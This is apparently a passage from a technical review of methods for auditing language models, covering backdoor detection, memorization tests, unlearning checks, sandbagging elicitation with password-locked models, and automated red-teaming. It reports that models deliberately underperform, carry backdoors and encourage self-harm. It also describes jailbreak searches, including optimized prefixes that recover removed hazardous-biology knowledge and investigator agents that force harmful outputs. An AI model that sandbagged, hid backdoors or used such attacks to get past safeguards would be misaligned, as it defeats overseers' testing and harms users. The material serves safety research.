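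$$\sum_\ell \bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The investigator then measures how much the two models still differ on a new, varied set of prompts and reads the prompts with the largest differences. This method requires no target string, judge or generated answer.

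Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 models. For the Harry Potter backdoor, general questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and messages expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. Neither group sets off the backdoor, so a search that checks outputs would have discarded both, even though together they nearly describe the trigger.

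The method also worked on a backdoor whose payload had no fixed wording, which made the model adopt an inappropriate romantic tone when users disclosed acute distress. Messages about the recent death of a parent or a serious diagnosis in the family scored more than six standard deviations above average. BAIT would have no single sentence to rebuild, and the Microsoft scanner's two tests would probably detect nothing, because the answers would be neither identical nor insecure code.

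The method is weak on arbitrary strings, because they have no related topics that could appear in an ordinary set of prompts. Two of the models came from the 2024 competition that Rando and colleagues ran, where each trigger was a fixed suffix that turned off refusals. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar subjects scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals but did not help identify the suffix. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because the clean model had different safety training and would have handled such requests differently anyway.

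The choice of clean model matters. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared two backdoored Qwen models with a clean Llama model instead of a clean Qwen one, a measure of ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A random order would score 0.28. The prompts may also have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

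The method ranks prompts, but a high rank doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has some prompts at the top, and the highest 5% of 518 groups is always about 26 groups. An unmodified Qwen2.5 chat model scored highest on politically sensitive topics in China, which the researchers note may reflect deliberate censorship or some other effect of its training. A person therefore has to decide which unusual responses are harmful, so the objection that Hughes and colleagues raise applies here too.

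Haselhorst and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches by scoring the 512 outputs they had sampled from the Harry Potter model. The only relevant output, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, ranked second. The number 13427 ranked first, and a statement about arithmetic ranked third.

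## Does forcing an answer show that the model could already give it?

Testers can also search for a prompt that produces a known string to find out what a model knows. If a prompt makes the model write out a passage from a novel, they may conclude that it memorized the passage in training. If a prompt makes it pick the right answer to a question about viruses, they may conclude that it already knew the answer, even if it had seemed ignorant or its developers had tried to remove the knowledge. Both conclusions assume that the answer came from the model, but the search may have put it into the prompt, because the token-forcing loss is computed from the answer.

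Getting a model to output a passage clearly doesn't show that it already knew the passage if the prompt contains the text and an instruction to repeat it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, point out that if any prompt is allowed, a model that is good at repeating text counts as having "memorized" everything. Optimized prompts are harder to judge because they usually look like gibberish and may carry the answer in a form that nobody recognizes.

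### How much a prompt can carry

One bit is the information it takes to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Twenty tokens, each chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to

$$20 \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 332 \text{ bits}$$

The answer to a four-option question takes only 2 bits, so one such prompt, at 332 bits, could encode the answers to up to 166 questions. This is an upper limit, because the model may not be able to decode them. But a prompt that conveys only 2 bits to the model can still invalidate a test on a single question.

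A search over prompts can find one that produces correct answers by chance. Suppose every change to the prompt reshuffles the model's answers to six four-option questions at random. One prompt in four then produces the right answer to a given question, and one in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ produces the right answer to all six. GCG scored 512 candidates per step in its original settings, so eight steps would on average find one such prompt, even if the model had learned nothing about the subject.

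The search can put the answers to its own questions into the prompt through the loss, so the prompt should be tested on questions the search didn't use. On 100 new four-choice questions, a guesser would get about 25 right, and would get more than 40 right less than once in a thousand tries.

Held-out questions don't exclude every kind of leak. If "C" is the right answer to 40% of the questions, a prompt that makes the model always choose "C" will score 40% on new questions too. Similarly, in searches for factual knowledge such as AutoPrompt, a prompt for people's birthplaces could gain accuracy by making large cities more likely for everyone. Testers can guard against this by balancing the answers or comparing the prompt's score with that of the best constant answer.

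### Which strings a prompt can reach

Some forced outputs clearly come from the prompt. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose a sequence of random digits and used GCG to find 256 tokens that made Llama-2-7B-Chat write it every time. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Fifteen random digits contain about 50 bits, while 256 tokens from the search's allowed set can carry about 3,700, so forcing the number doesn't show that the model already contained it. In another test, a prompt made only of Chinese characters forced a web address that was new to the model. Longer digit strings needed longer prompts, and Geiping and colleagues suspect that prompt length may have to grow faster than target length, although their measurements were noisy.

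One of their experiments does show where the text came from. They optimized a single prompt on many different system prompts to make the model repeat whichever one it had been given. The best example they show for Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced about 90% of the text of system prompts not used in the optimization. The optimized tokens couldn't have contained that text, so the model must have copied it from its context.

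Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often a short prompt can force a single token. They placed up to ten optimized tokens in front of a Wikipedia passage and tried to make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. On Falcon-7B, they succeeded for 97% of the tokens that actually came next, 89% of the 75 tokens already ranked most likely, and 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking. These figures are lower bounds on the share of tokens that can be forced.

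The first two figures matter most for multiple-choice tests. After a question with four options, the letters A to D are normally all among the most likely next tokens, so a search can probably force a wrong letter nearly as often as the right one. A tester can check this by running the same search for each wrong option. If the wrong options are just as easy to force, forcing the right one isn't evidence that the model knew the answer.

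Counting bits, however, exaggerates what prompts can do. Ten Falcon tokens can carry 160 bits and the target takes only 16, yet the search succeeded just 46% of the time.

A mathematical result goes further, but for a different kind of input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that nearly every network with a common transformer design can produce any output if someone controls the vectors that enter it. The main idea is short. Each part of such a network adds a correction to its input:

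$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalization step that rescales its input to a standard size. The correction therefore stays below some limit $C$, however large $x$ is. Producing an output $y$ requires an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side is continuous and never longer than $\lVert y \rVert + C$, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required $x$. Since every part has this property, the chained parts have it too.

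To illustrate the result, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. They therefore warn against treating an output as evidence of what was in the training data, especially when the input is unusual. The proof doesn't cover ordinary prompts, whose tokens come from a limited set, or text that a model generates one token at a time.

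They also observe that forcing a model to produce a known text reveals nothing to the person who supplied it. An affirmative opening, however, can be followed by text that person hasn't seen. This is an advantage when testing what a model knows, because a search toward "Sure, here is" doesn't use the answer and so can't leak it.

### Memorization as compression

A tester who asks whether a model memorized a particular passage has no held-out questions to fall back on. Schwarzschild and colleagues limit the length of the prompt instead. Their *adversarial compression ratio* for a model $M$ and a text $y$ is

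$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model write exactly $y$ under greedy decoding, and the bars count tokens. In their experiments a text counts as memorized if the ratio exceeds 1, which means that a prompt shorter than the text can produce it. A 24-token quotation that a six-token prompt forces has a ratio of at least 4.

The ratio is estimated by using GCG to search for the shortest prompt that produces the target string. The search starts with five random tokens. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The shortest prompt it finds may not be the shortest that exists, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

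They then used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, to check the measure on texts of known status. None of 100 random token sequences had a ratio above 1. Simple counting nearly guarantees this result. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^m$ strings of $m$ tokens but only $V^{m-1}$ prompts one token shorter, and each prompt yields one output. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that a shorter prompt exists for a random string is therefore about 1 in 50,000.

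The second control, sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, was more informative. These sentences also never had a ratio above 1, and counting alone doesn't guarantee that, because ordinary text is predictable. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains an average of 5 bits of information per token, given the model's predictions. The sentence then contains 100 bits, while seven tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 109. If prompts were perfectly efficient codes, a seven-token prompt could force a sentence absent from the model's training data, with a ratio of almost 3. The news sentences suggest that real prompts are much less efficient. The threshold of 1 is therefore supported by experiments but not proven, and a better search or a more capable model might require a higher one.

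Pythia-1.4B had a ratio above 1 for 47% of famous quotations and for 11% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. The paraphrases above 1 could be false alarms, but they may also keep enough of the original wording for the model's memory of the quotation to help. Schwarzschild and colleagues set aside another kind of exception, such as a short instruction to count to 1,000, which produces a very long output and therefore a very high ratio even though the model computes the numbers instead of recalling them.

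They leave the threshold open. One alternative is to count a text as memorized only if the model compresses it better than an ordinary compression program does. Far fewer texts meet that threshold.

### Testing whether unlearning removed anything

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds certain knowledge. A common check is to give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it can finish it. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this check with their own measure, which uses short prompts to force the text. They trained a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of this data. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model couldn't complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts still forced a considerable share of them.

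Other researchers had trained a version of Llama-2 to forget Harry Potter, but nearly as many of the Harry Potter texts had a ratio above 1 after that training as before. A separate test gives cleaner evidence that the knowledge was still there, because its target string was only an affirmative reply and the search had no information about the true answer. The search drew out 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the one trained to forget them.

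*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods for removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, RMU and NPO, with ordinary safety training using DPO. RMU disrupts the model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up, NPO trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely, and DPO trains it to prefer refusals. The table shows accuracy on 1,273 four-option questions about hazardous biology. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 64.4%.

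| What the researchers did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Added an optimized prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Finetuned on five examples from the removed topic | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Finetuned on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removed a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

For the second row, Łucki and colleagues optimized a prefix toward a target string, the beginning of the original model's answer. The loss was also lower when activations resembled the original model's. They optimized the prefix on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the altered model had not.

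The search had seen only six questions, so the prefix could have carried at most six answers from it. Those answers amount to 12 bits, and encoding all of them would add less than half a percentage point to the score. The rest of the improvement must come from knowledge that was still in the model. The prefix's length alone doesn't rule out that it carried the answers. A model that had the answers to 490 questions and guessed the rest would score 54%. Storing those answers takes about 980 bits, and the prefixes had at least 100 tokens, enough to hold almost 1,500 bits.

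Finetuning raises the same concern, because training examples can teach a model the knowledge they are supposed to reveal. The fourth row is more convincing than the third because ten examples on other topics can hardly teach a model enough hazardous biology to double its score.

A recovered score doesn't necessarily mean the model has recovered the skill, though. The researchers counted whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the model's answer, which is only a proxy for the ability to explain or apply the material. RMU makes a model write gibberish on hazardous topics. Some prefixes restored normal conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best scores didn't necessarily restore conversation.

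Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute that failure to the noise that RMU adds to the activations, which interferes with the standard search. If so, the failure doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Similarly, the lower scores for NPO could mean that NPO erased part of the knowledge or that the methods were too weak to recover it. NPO also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of the loss may be general damage to the model.

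### Models with a known hidden skill

With most models, a tester who fails to elicit a skill can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the method failed to bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models with skills they deliberately hid. A *password-locked model* imitates a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it doesn't. They then try to recover the strong behavior without the password. The aim is to prepare for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test.

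Their definition of a hidden skill already excludes leakage. A model has a capability if it shows it in response to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, to test whether a model knows French words, a reasonable prompt could ask it to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock the models by finetuning. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less to learn from.

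Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning that only marked answers as right or wrong still recovered most of the skill in coding and in criticizing code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward because it imitated such a weak model. Demonstrations from a mediocre model left much of the hidden skill undiscovered, no matter how many were used. This matters for the most capable models because the humans demonstrating tasks to them may be less skilled than the models are.

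*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), added tests of prompting and of steering the model's activations. It also introduced models made harder to unlock by circuit breaking, which trains their internal states to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model. The useful techniques were showing the model worked examples and prefilling its answer, and combining them helped. Steering failed on these questions, although an early version of the abstract listed it among the methods that worked. On programming tasks, only finetuning, either on good solutions or on examples that train a model not to refuse, unlocked the circuit-broken model.

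Multiple-choice questions were easier than code for prompting but harder for finetuning, which makes sense given the length of the answers. When the answer is a letter, a prompt has to overcome the lock for only one token. A program needs hundreds of correct tokens, and the model can fall back into its weak behavior at any of them. In finetuning, those hundreds of tokens help because they show the model in detail which behavior to return to.

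*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) contradicts the earlier verdict on steering. It reports that a more precise edit of the activations recovers as much capability as finetuning does on password-locked models. An edit derived from one dataset also worked on another with no loss of performance, so it can't simply have contained the first dataset's answers. The method's assumptions don't hold for circuit-broken models.

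*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's activations when it hides a skill with its activations when it shows the skill. A tester who could make the model show the skill would already have the password, so the researchers use a prefilled answer instead, because prefilling partly recovers the skill and needs neither demonstrations nor training.

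Work on locked models thus relies on finetuning, ordinary prompting and changes to activations. Of the studies of hidden knowledge described here, only those by Schwarzschild and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues optimize a prompt toward an answer, and neither used a model with a deliberately hidden skill. Direct evidence on how well prompt optimization detects sandbagging is therefore scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues also caution that their models are a poor test for jailbreak-style prompts because they made no special effort to train the models to resist such prompts.

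A suitable experiment would optimize a prompt on some of a locked model's problems and test it on the others. The locked model is known to have the skill, so every failure would count as a failure of the search to elicit it. Running the same search on the weak model that the locked one imitates would measure the opposite error, crediting a model with a skill it lacks, because any improvement there would have to come from the prompt.

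## How can rare behaviors be searched for without fixing their wording?

Some of the failures that worry alignment researchers are rare and have no standard wording. A chatbot might encourage one distressed user in a million to hurt themselves, and it could do so in countless ways. A fixed target string covers only one of these, and random sampling could require millions of answers to find a case. The REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues doesn't depend on wording, but it provides little guidance when the judge scores every answer 0. A search for rare behavior therefore needs a description of the behavior instead of a target string, and a way to tell which prompts come close before any of them succeeds.

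### Searching over prompt and output together

One early approach was to let the search choose the string. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, changed the prompt and the output at the same time. The tester writes an auditing objective $\phi(x, o)$, which scores a prompt $x$ together with an output $o$. To find toxic answers to innocent prompts, for example, $\phi$ rewards harmless words in $x$ and toxic words in $o$. The search then maximizes

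$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The second term is the token-forcing loss for $o$ with its sign reversed. Unlike GCG, the search can also change $o$, so if the model is very unlikely to write one insult, the search can move to another.

The algorithm, ARCA, replaces one token at a time in either the prompt or the output. An output token has to be likely after the tokens before it and make the tokens after it likely. The gradient at the token's embedding reflects only the second requirement, and it is zero for the last output token. ARCA therefore computes each candidate's own probability exactly, using one forward pass that covers every candidate at that position. It estimates the candidate's effect on later tokens from gradients averaged over several randomly chosen tokens, then scores the best candidates exactly.

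Jones and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small models by 2023 standards. When the output was fixed as the name of a US senator, ARCA found a working prompt for GPT-2 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. When the output wasn't fixed and the search had to find a toxic one for a harmless prompt, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did. The results included derogatory statements about celebrities that nobody had written in advance.

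Searching for a property instead of a fixed string still requires a way to measure that property. Jones and colleagues found that their search returned text that neural toxicity classifiers labeled toxic but that wasn't. They switched to a cruder measure that gives each token its own probability of being toxic, and counted a search as successful if every prompt token was below 0.01 and at least one output token was above 0.5. This measure is harder to fool, but it would miss a threat made up of ordinary words. The measure for language switching could also be fooled, and accepted "faire affluent lieu versdu" as a French prompt, though nobody would write that in French.

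### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA has to start over for every search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a language model, the *investigator*, to write prompts for any target it is given. They started with exact strings, then extended the method to rubrics.

Let $y$ be the target string, $p$ the model under test and $\pi(x \mid y)$ the investigator's distribution over prompts. The objective to maximize is

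$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta_1 H(\pi) - \beta_2 H(\pi, p)$$

The first term is the average token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. The second is the investigator's entropy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x \mid y)]$, which rewards variety. The third is the cross-entropy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]$, which is large when the model assigns the prompts low probability, so subtracting it rewards fluency.

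With both weights set to 1, the objective has a simple meaning. Bayes' rule says that $p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(x \mid y) \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\bigr)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the best investigator reproduces $p(x \mid y)$, the *posterior* distribution over prompts, which describes how likely each prompt is to have come first, given that the model wrote $y$. Suppose one prompt produces the string 90% of the time but has a probability of $10^{-30}$ as a piece of text, while another produces it 1% of the time and has a probability of $10^{-20}$. GCG would rank the first higher. The posterior probability of the second is about a hundred million times greater, so the posterior ranking is more useful for someone who wants to know what users might run into.

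In their main test on web text, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. This gave naturalness much less weight than it has in the posterior, although the investigator's training on ordinary text also kept its prompts readable.

Li and colleagues first had the model continue a million passages from the web, then trained the investigator to guess each passage from its continuation. This taught the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but they seldom made the model produce the exact target string. In the next stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each target, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to favor whichever prompt in a pair made the target more likely.

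At this point some investigators collapsed to a single strategy, mostly writing "repeat after me" followed by the target string. Such prompts score very well on the first term of the objective, but they show only that the model can copy.

The remedy is to train further investigators and penalize them for reusing earlier prompts. In round $i$, the reward is

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar\pi_{i-1}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$$

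where $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is a weighted average of the investigators so far. With $\lambda = 0.5$, suppose a "repeat after me" prompt has a log-score of −0.5 and a log-probability of −10 under the earlier investigators. Its reward is 4.5. A new kind of prompt with a log-score of −2 and a log-probability of −60 gets 28, although it forces the string less reliably. Li and colleagues show that this procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimization, which repeatedly solves a simplified version of a hard problem and averages the solutions.

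Prompts found in later rounds led up to the target string with a table of facts, a summary or the start of a natural sentence. For "most inexhaustible source of magic", one prompt introduced a famous quotation from J. K. Rowling and stopped just before those words. The table gives results on 4,096 continuations of web text. Higher scores mean that the prompts made the target string more likely.

| Investigator | Average score | Average score of the best prompt per string | Entropy |
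|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on reversed pairs | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO (first round) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round alone | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator's typical prompt was worse than the DPO investigator's, but its best prompt was better, presumably because different strategies work for different strings.

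### From a string to a rubric

A *rubric* describes in ordinary language what a response must do to count as the behavior. Li and colleagues write it as a question $R$ with a desired answer $a$. For example, the question might be whether the response supports a certain false claim, with "yes" as the desired answer. Given the question and a response $y$, a verifier model assigns the desired answer a probability $p_v(a \mid R, y)$.

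In the first stage of the search, one model learns to write responses that the verifier accepts, with the same rewards for variety and fluency as before. In the second, the string investigator looks for prompts that make the model under test write those responses. For the final count, the model under test answers each prompt freely and the verifier checks the answer against the rubric, so any wording that meets the rubric counts.

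The second stage still targets exact strings, however. A model now writes many of them instead of a tester writing one, but the search has no target for a failure that the first stage never writes down. Li and colleagues also tried optimizing prompts directly for the verifier's score, which would have avoided this problem, but it worked significantly worse. Geisler and colleagues likewise needed a seed string to start their search.

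All the jailbreak experiments used target strings. With 25 prompts per target, the investigator made Llama-3.1 8B write 98.8% of AdvBench's harmful strings exactly. For harmful requests, the target was again an affirmative opening, and the reward also included a judge's verdict to discourage responses that agreed to help but didn't. On 50 such requests, the success rate was 42% after the first training stage and 98% to 100% after DPO. Li and colleagues caution that the GPT-4-based grader sometimes counts harmless answers as harmful.

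Prompts written for the 8-billion-parameter Llama also worked for 98% of requests to Llama-3.3 70B and 26% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that transfer may have come from human-written jailbreaks, because the investigator's first training stage used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may contain them. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate fell to zero on Claude but was still 100% on the 8B Llama and 88% on the 70B one.

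The 3,600 hallucination rubrics were based on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and each described a response supporting a wrong answer. The 3,804 aberrant-behavior rubrics came from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and one described intrusive thoughts and repetitive attempts to suppress them. Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both the model under test and the verifier. The combined investigator succeeded on 85.2% of the hallucination rubrics and 80.7% of the aberrant-behavior rubrics.

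Those rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every prompt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of 25 prompts would succeed about 84% of the time. The reinforcement stages added little, because the investigator had already reached 81.7% and 75.5% after its first training stage. The models evidently produced these behaviors fairly often when prompted in roughly the right way, so the experiment is less informative about behaviors that almost never occur.

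### Rewarding answers the model hardly ever gives

When a behavior is very rare, nearly all of the investigator's prompts fail and get the same score. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) addresses this problem with the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method samples from a separate *proposal model* that shows the behavior more readily, which gives a smoother reward.

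Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the formula. Let $S(x, y)$ be a judge's score, shifted so that a perfect answer gets 0 and all others are negative. The quantity of interest is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda S(x, y)}$$

A perfect answer has a weight of 1 in this sum. On a scale from −100 to 0 with $\lambda = 1$, an answer that scores −17 has a weight of only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so $Z(x)$ is close to the probability that the model gives a perfect answer.

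Now let $q(y \mid x)$ be the proposal model's distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average over the proposal's answers, and since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log Z(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[\lambda S(x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for one sampled answer. It goes up when the answer fits the rubric and when the original model is more likely to write it. The last term corrects for the proposal model being more likely to give such answers.

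This is a direct generalization of the token-forcing loss. If the proposal always writes the same string $t$, then $\log q = 0$ and the reward is $-L(x)$ plus a constant. If it spreads over many wordings, they all count. Suppose it writes 1,000 perfect answers with equal probability, and the original model gives each of them a probability of $10^{-9}$. Every sample then gets

$$\log 10^{-9} - \log 10^{-3} = -13.8$$

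which is the logarithm of one in a million, the true total for those answers. A search for just one of them would see −20.7 and underestimate the behavior a thousandfold. PRBO has the same blind spot on a larger scale, since failures that the proposal never writes don't raise the bound.

According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, agents trained with PRBO found previously unknown behaviors in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

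Burzyński and colleagues tested PRBO on harder and more recent targets. As the proposal, they used a version of each target retrained to refuse less. They trained one investigator on eight harmful requests and tested it on 39 others. It succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemma 4 31B, compared with 7.0% for an investigator trained on the judge's score alone. On GPT-OSS-120B the gap was much smaller, 62.8% versus 56.4%.

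But PRBO nearly always failed when Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each request. In 40 of 48 such runs, the investigator kept refusing to write the prompts. A tester who saw only the zero success rate might have wrongly concluded that the target was robust. PRBO was also sensitive to its settings. On one request, the researchers tried 17 combinations, and only two produced any fully successful answer.

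### From one prompt to a rate in ordinary use

PRBO's formula concerns what a model does after a given prompt. To know how often users would see the behavior, one also has to allow for how rarely anyone would write such a prompt. The same inequality can cover this. Let $p_0(x)$ be the distribution of ordinary prompts, $\pi(x)$ the distribution found by the search, and $s(x)$ the chance that prompt $x$ produces the behavior. The overall rate is

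$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[s(x)] \geq \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\frac{p_0(x)}{\pi(x)}\, s(x)\right]$$

The two sides are equal if the search can reach every prompt that matters. Taking logarithms and using the same step as before gives

$$\log P \geq \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\log s(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

The bound is the average log-score on the search's prompts minus their divergence from ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues' objective for strings has this form when both weights are 1.

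Suppose the average log-score is −1, which corresponds to a success rate of around 37%, and the divergence is 12 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The bound is then $e^{-13}$, or about 2 in a million. A service that receives 100 million such prompts a day could expect to see the behavior at least 200 times a day.

Such a calculation faces two practical problems. First, a single prompt with no chance of success would make the average log-score minus infinity, so the score has to be softened, as $Z(x)$ is. Second, someone has to specify $p_0$. A language model's own probability for a text is a convenient substitute, but users don't write prompts in proportion to it. Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce's searches find situations that might elicit a behavior without showing how likely those situations are in the real world. To address this, the lab proposes measuring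 behavior on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

A low lower bound doesn't show that a behavior is rare, because the search may have missed a more common way for it to arise. For example, a bound of 2 in a million is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100.

### Estimating and forecasting rates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the rate itself instead of bounding it. One of their two approaches, importance sampling, uses the average on the right-hand side of the first inequality above, without taking logarithms. The search draws prompts that favor the rare output, then divides each success by how many times more common its prompt is in the search than in ordinary use. If every prompt is 10,000 times more common and half of them produce the output, the estimate is 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.00005.

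Unlike this method, the other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't depend on finding examples. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations, and computes how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from records of ordinary years. In tests on small transformers, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

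The rare event in those tests was that one particular token became the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton therefore didn't assume that a search must find a failure, but they kept a fixed target, which was a single token. Importance sampling would work with a rubric in principle, but it would require generating and judging an answer for each prompt. Extrapolation is harder to adapt, because a whole answer depends on many successive predictions and no single set of activations determines whether it satisfies a rubric.

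Researchers at Anthropic took another route in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to predict from a small test what would happen over a much larger number of queries. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would show the behavior, and looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of queries. The growth was regular. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the highest probability among $n$ queries, then roughly

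$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx A\, n^{-b}$$

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of $e^{-16}$ of producing the behavior, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a probability of $e^{-8}$. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows a hundredfold, so the forecast for the most dangerous of a million queries is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. The small test would almost certainly not have produced a single example of the behavior. The predictions held for up to a thousand times more queries than the researchers had used to make them.

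The method needs very small probabilities, and measuring a probability of $e^{-16}$ by repeated sampling would take impractically many samples. A forward pass gives the probability of a specific output directly, so the researchers used such outputs for part of their work, including instructions about dangerous chemicals. For those behaviors, the forecast covers only one text and not other ways of giving the same information. When they estimated the probability of a broader behavior by sampling, wording mattered less, but they couldn't measure the smallest probabilities. Both kinds of forecast assume that the test queries resemble those in deployment.

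### Searching for kinds of query

A single prompt that triggers a failure may never occur again. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of query in which a model often violates a *character specification*, a list of principles for how it should behave. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

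To score a category, one model writes a range of realistic queries in that category, and the model under test answers them. A reward model rates how badly each answer violates a given principle, and the score combines these ratings. A separate filter measures whether the queries openly ask for bad behavior, so that the search favors violations that would surprise the user.

Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the categories, with each category's score as the reward. This puts no pressure on the wording of individual queries, so they stay varied and natural. The second keeps a pool of the worst queries found so far and asks a strong language model what attributes they share. It then tests new queries from random categories and from categories that have only some of those attributes, adds the worst to the pool, and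 repeats.

They applied both methods to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, with 12 principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In every setting, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. The second method was usually faster, especially with few queries.

The failures came from requests that anyone might make. When asked for funny names of academic courses for women, a model offered sexist ones. Questions about future technology were much more likely to produce predictions that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Researchers would be unlikely to think of writing a target string for that combination. Rahn and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because models trained on separate datasets pick up accidental associations between features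 such as language, format and topic, as *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes.

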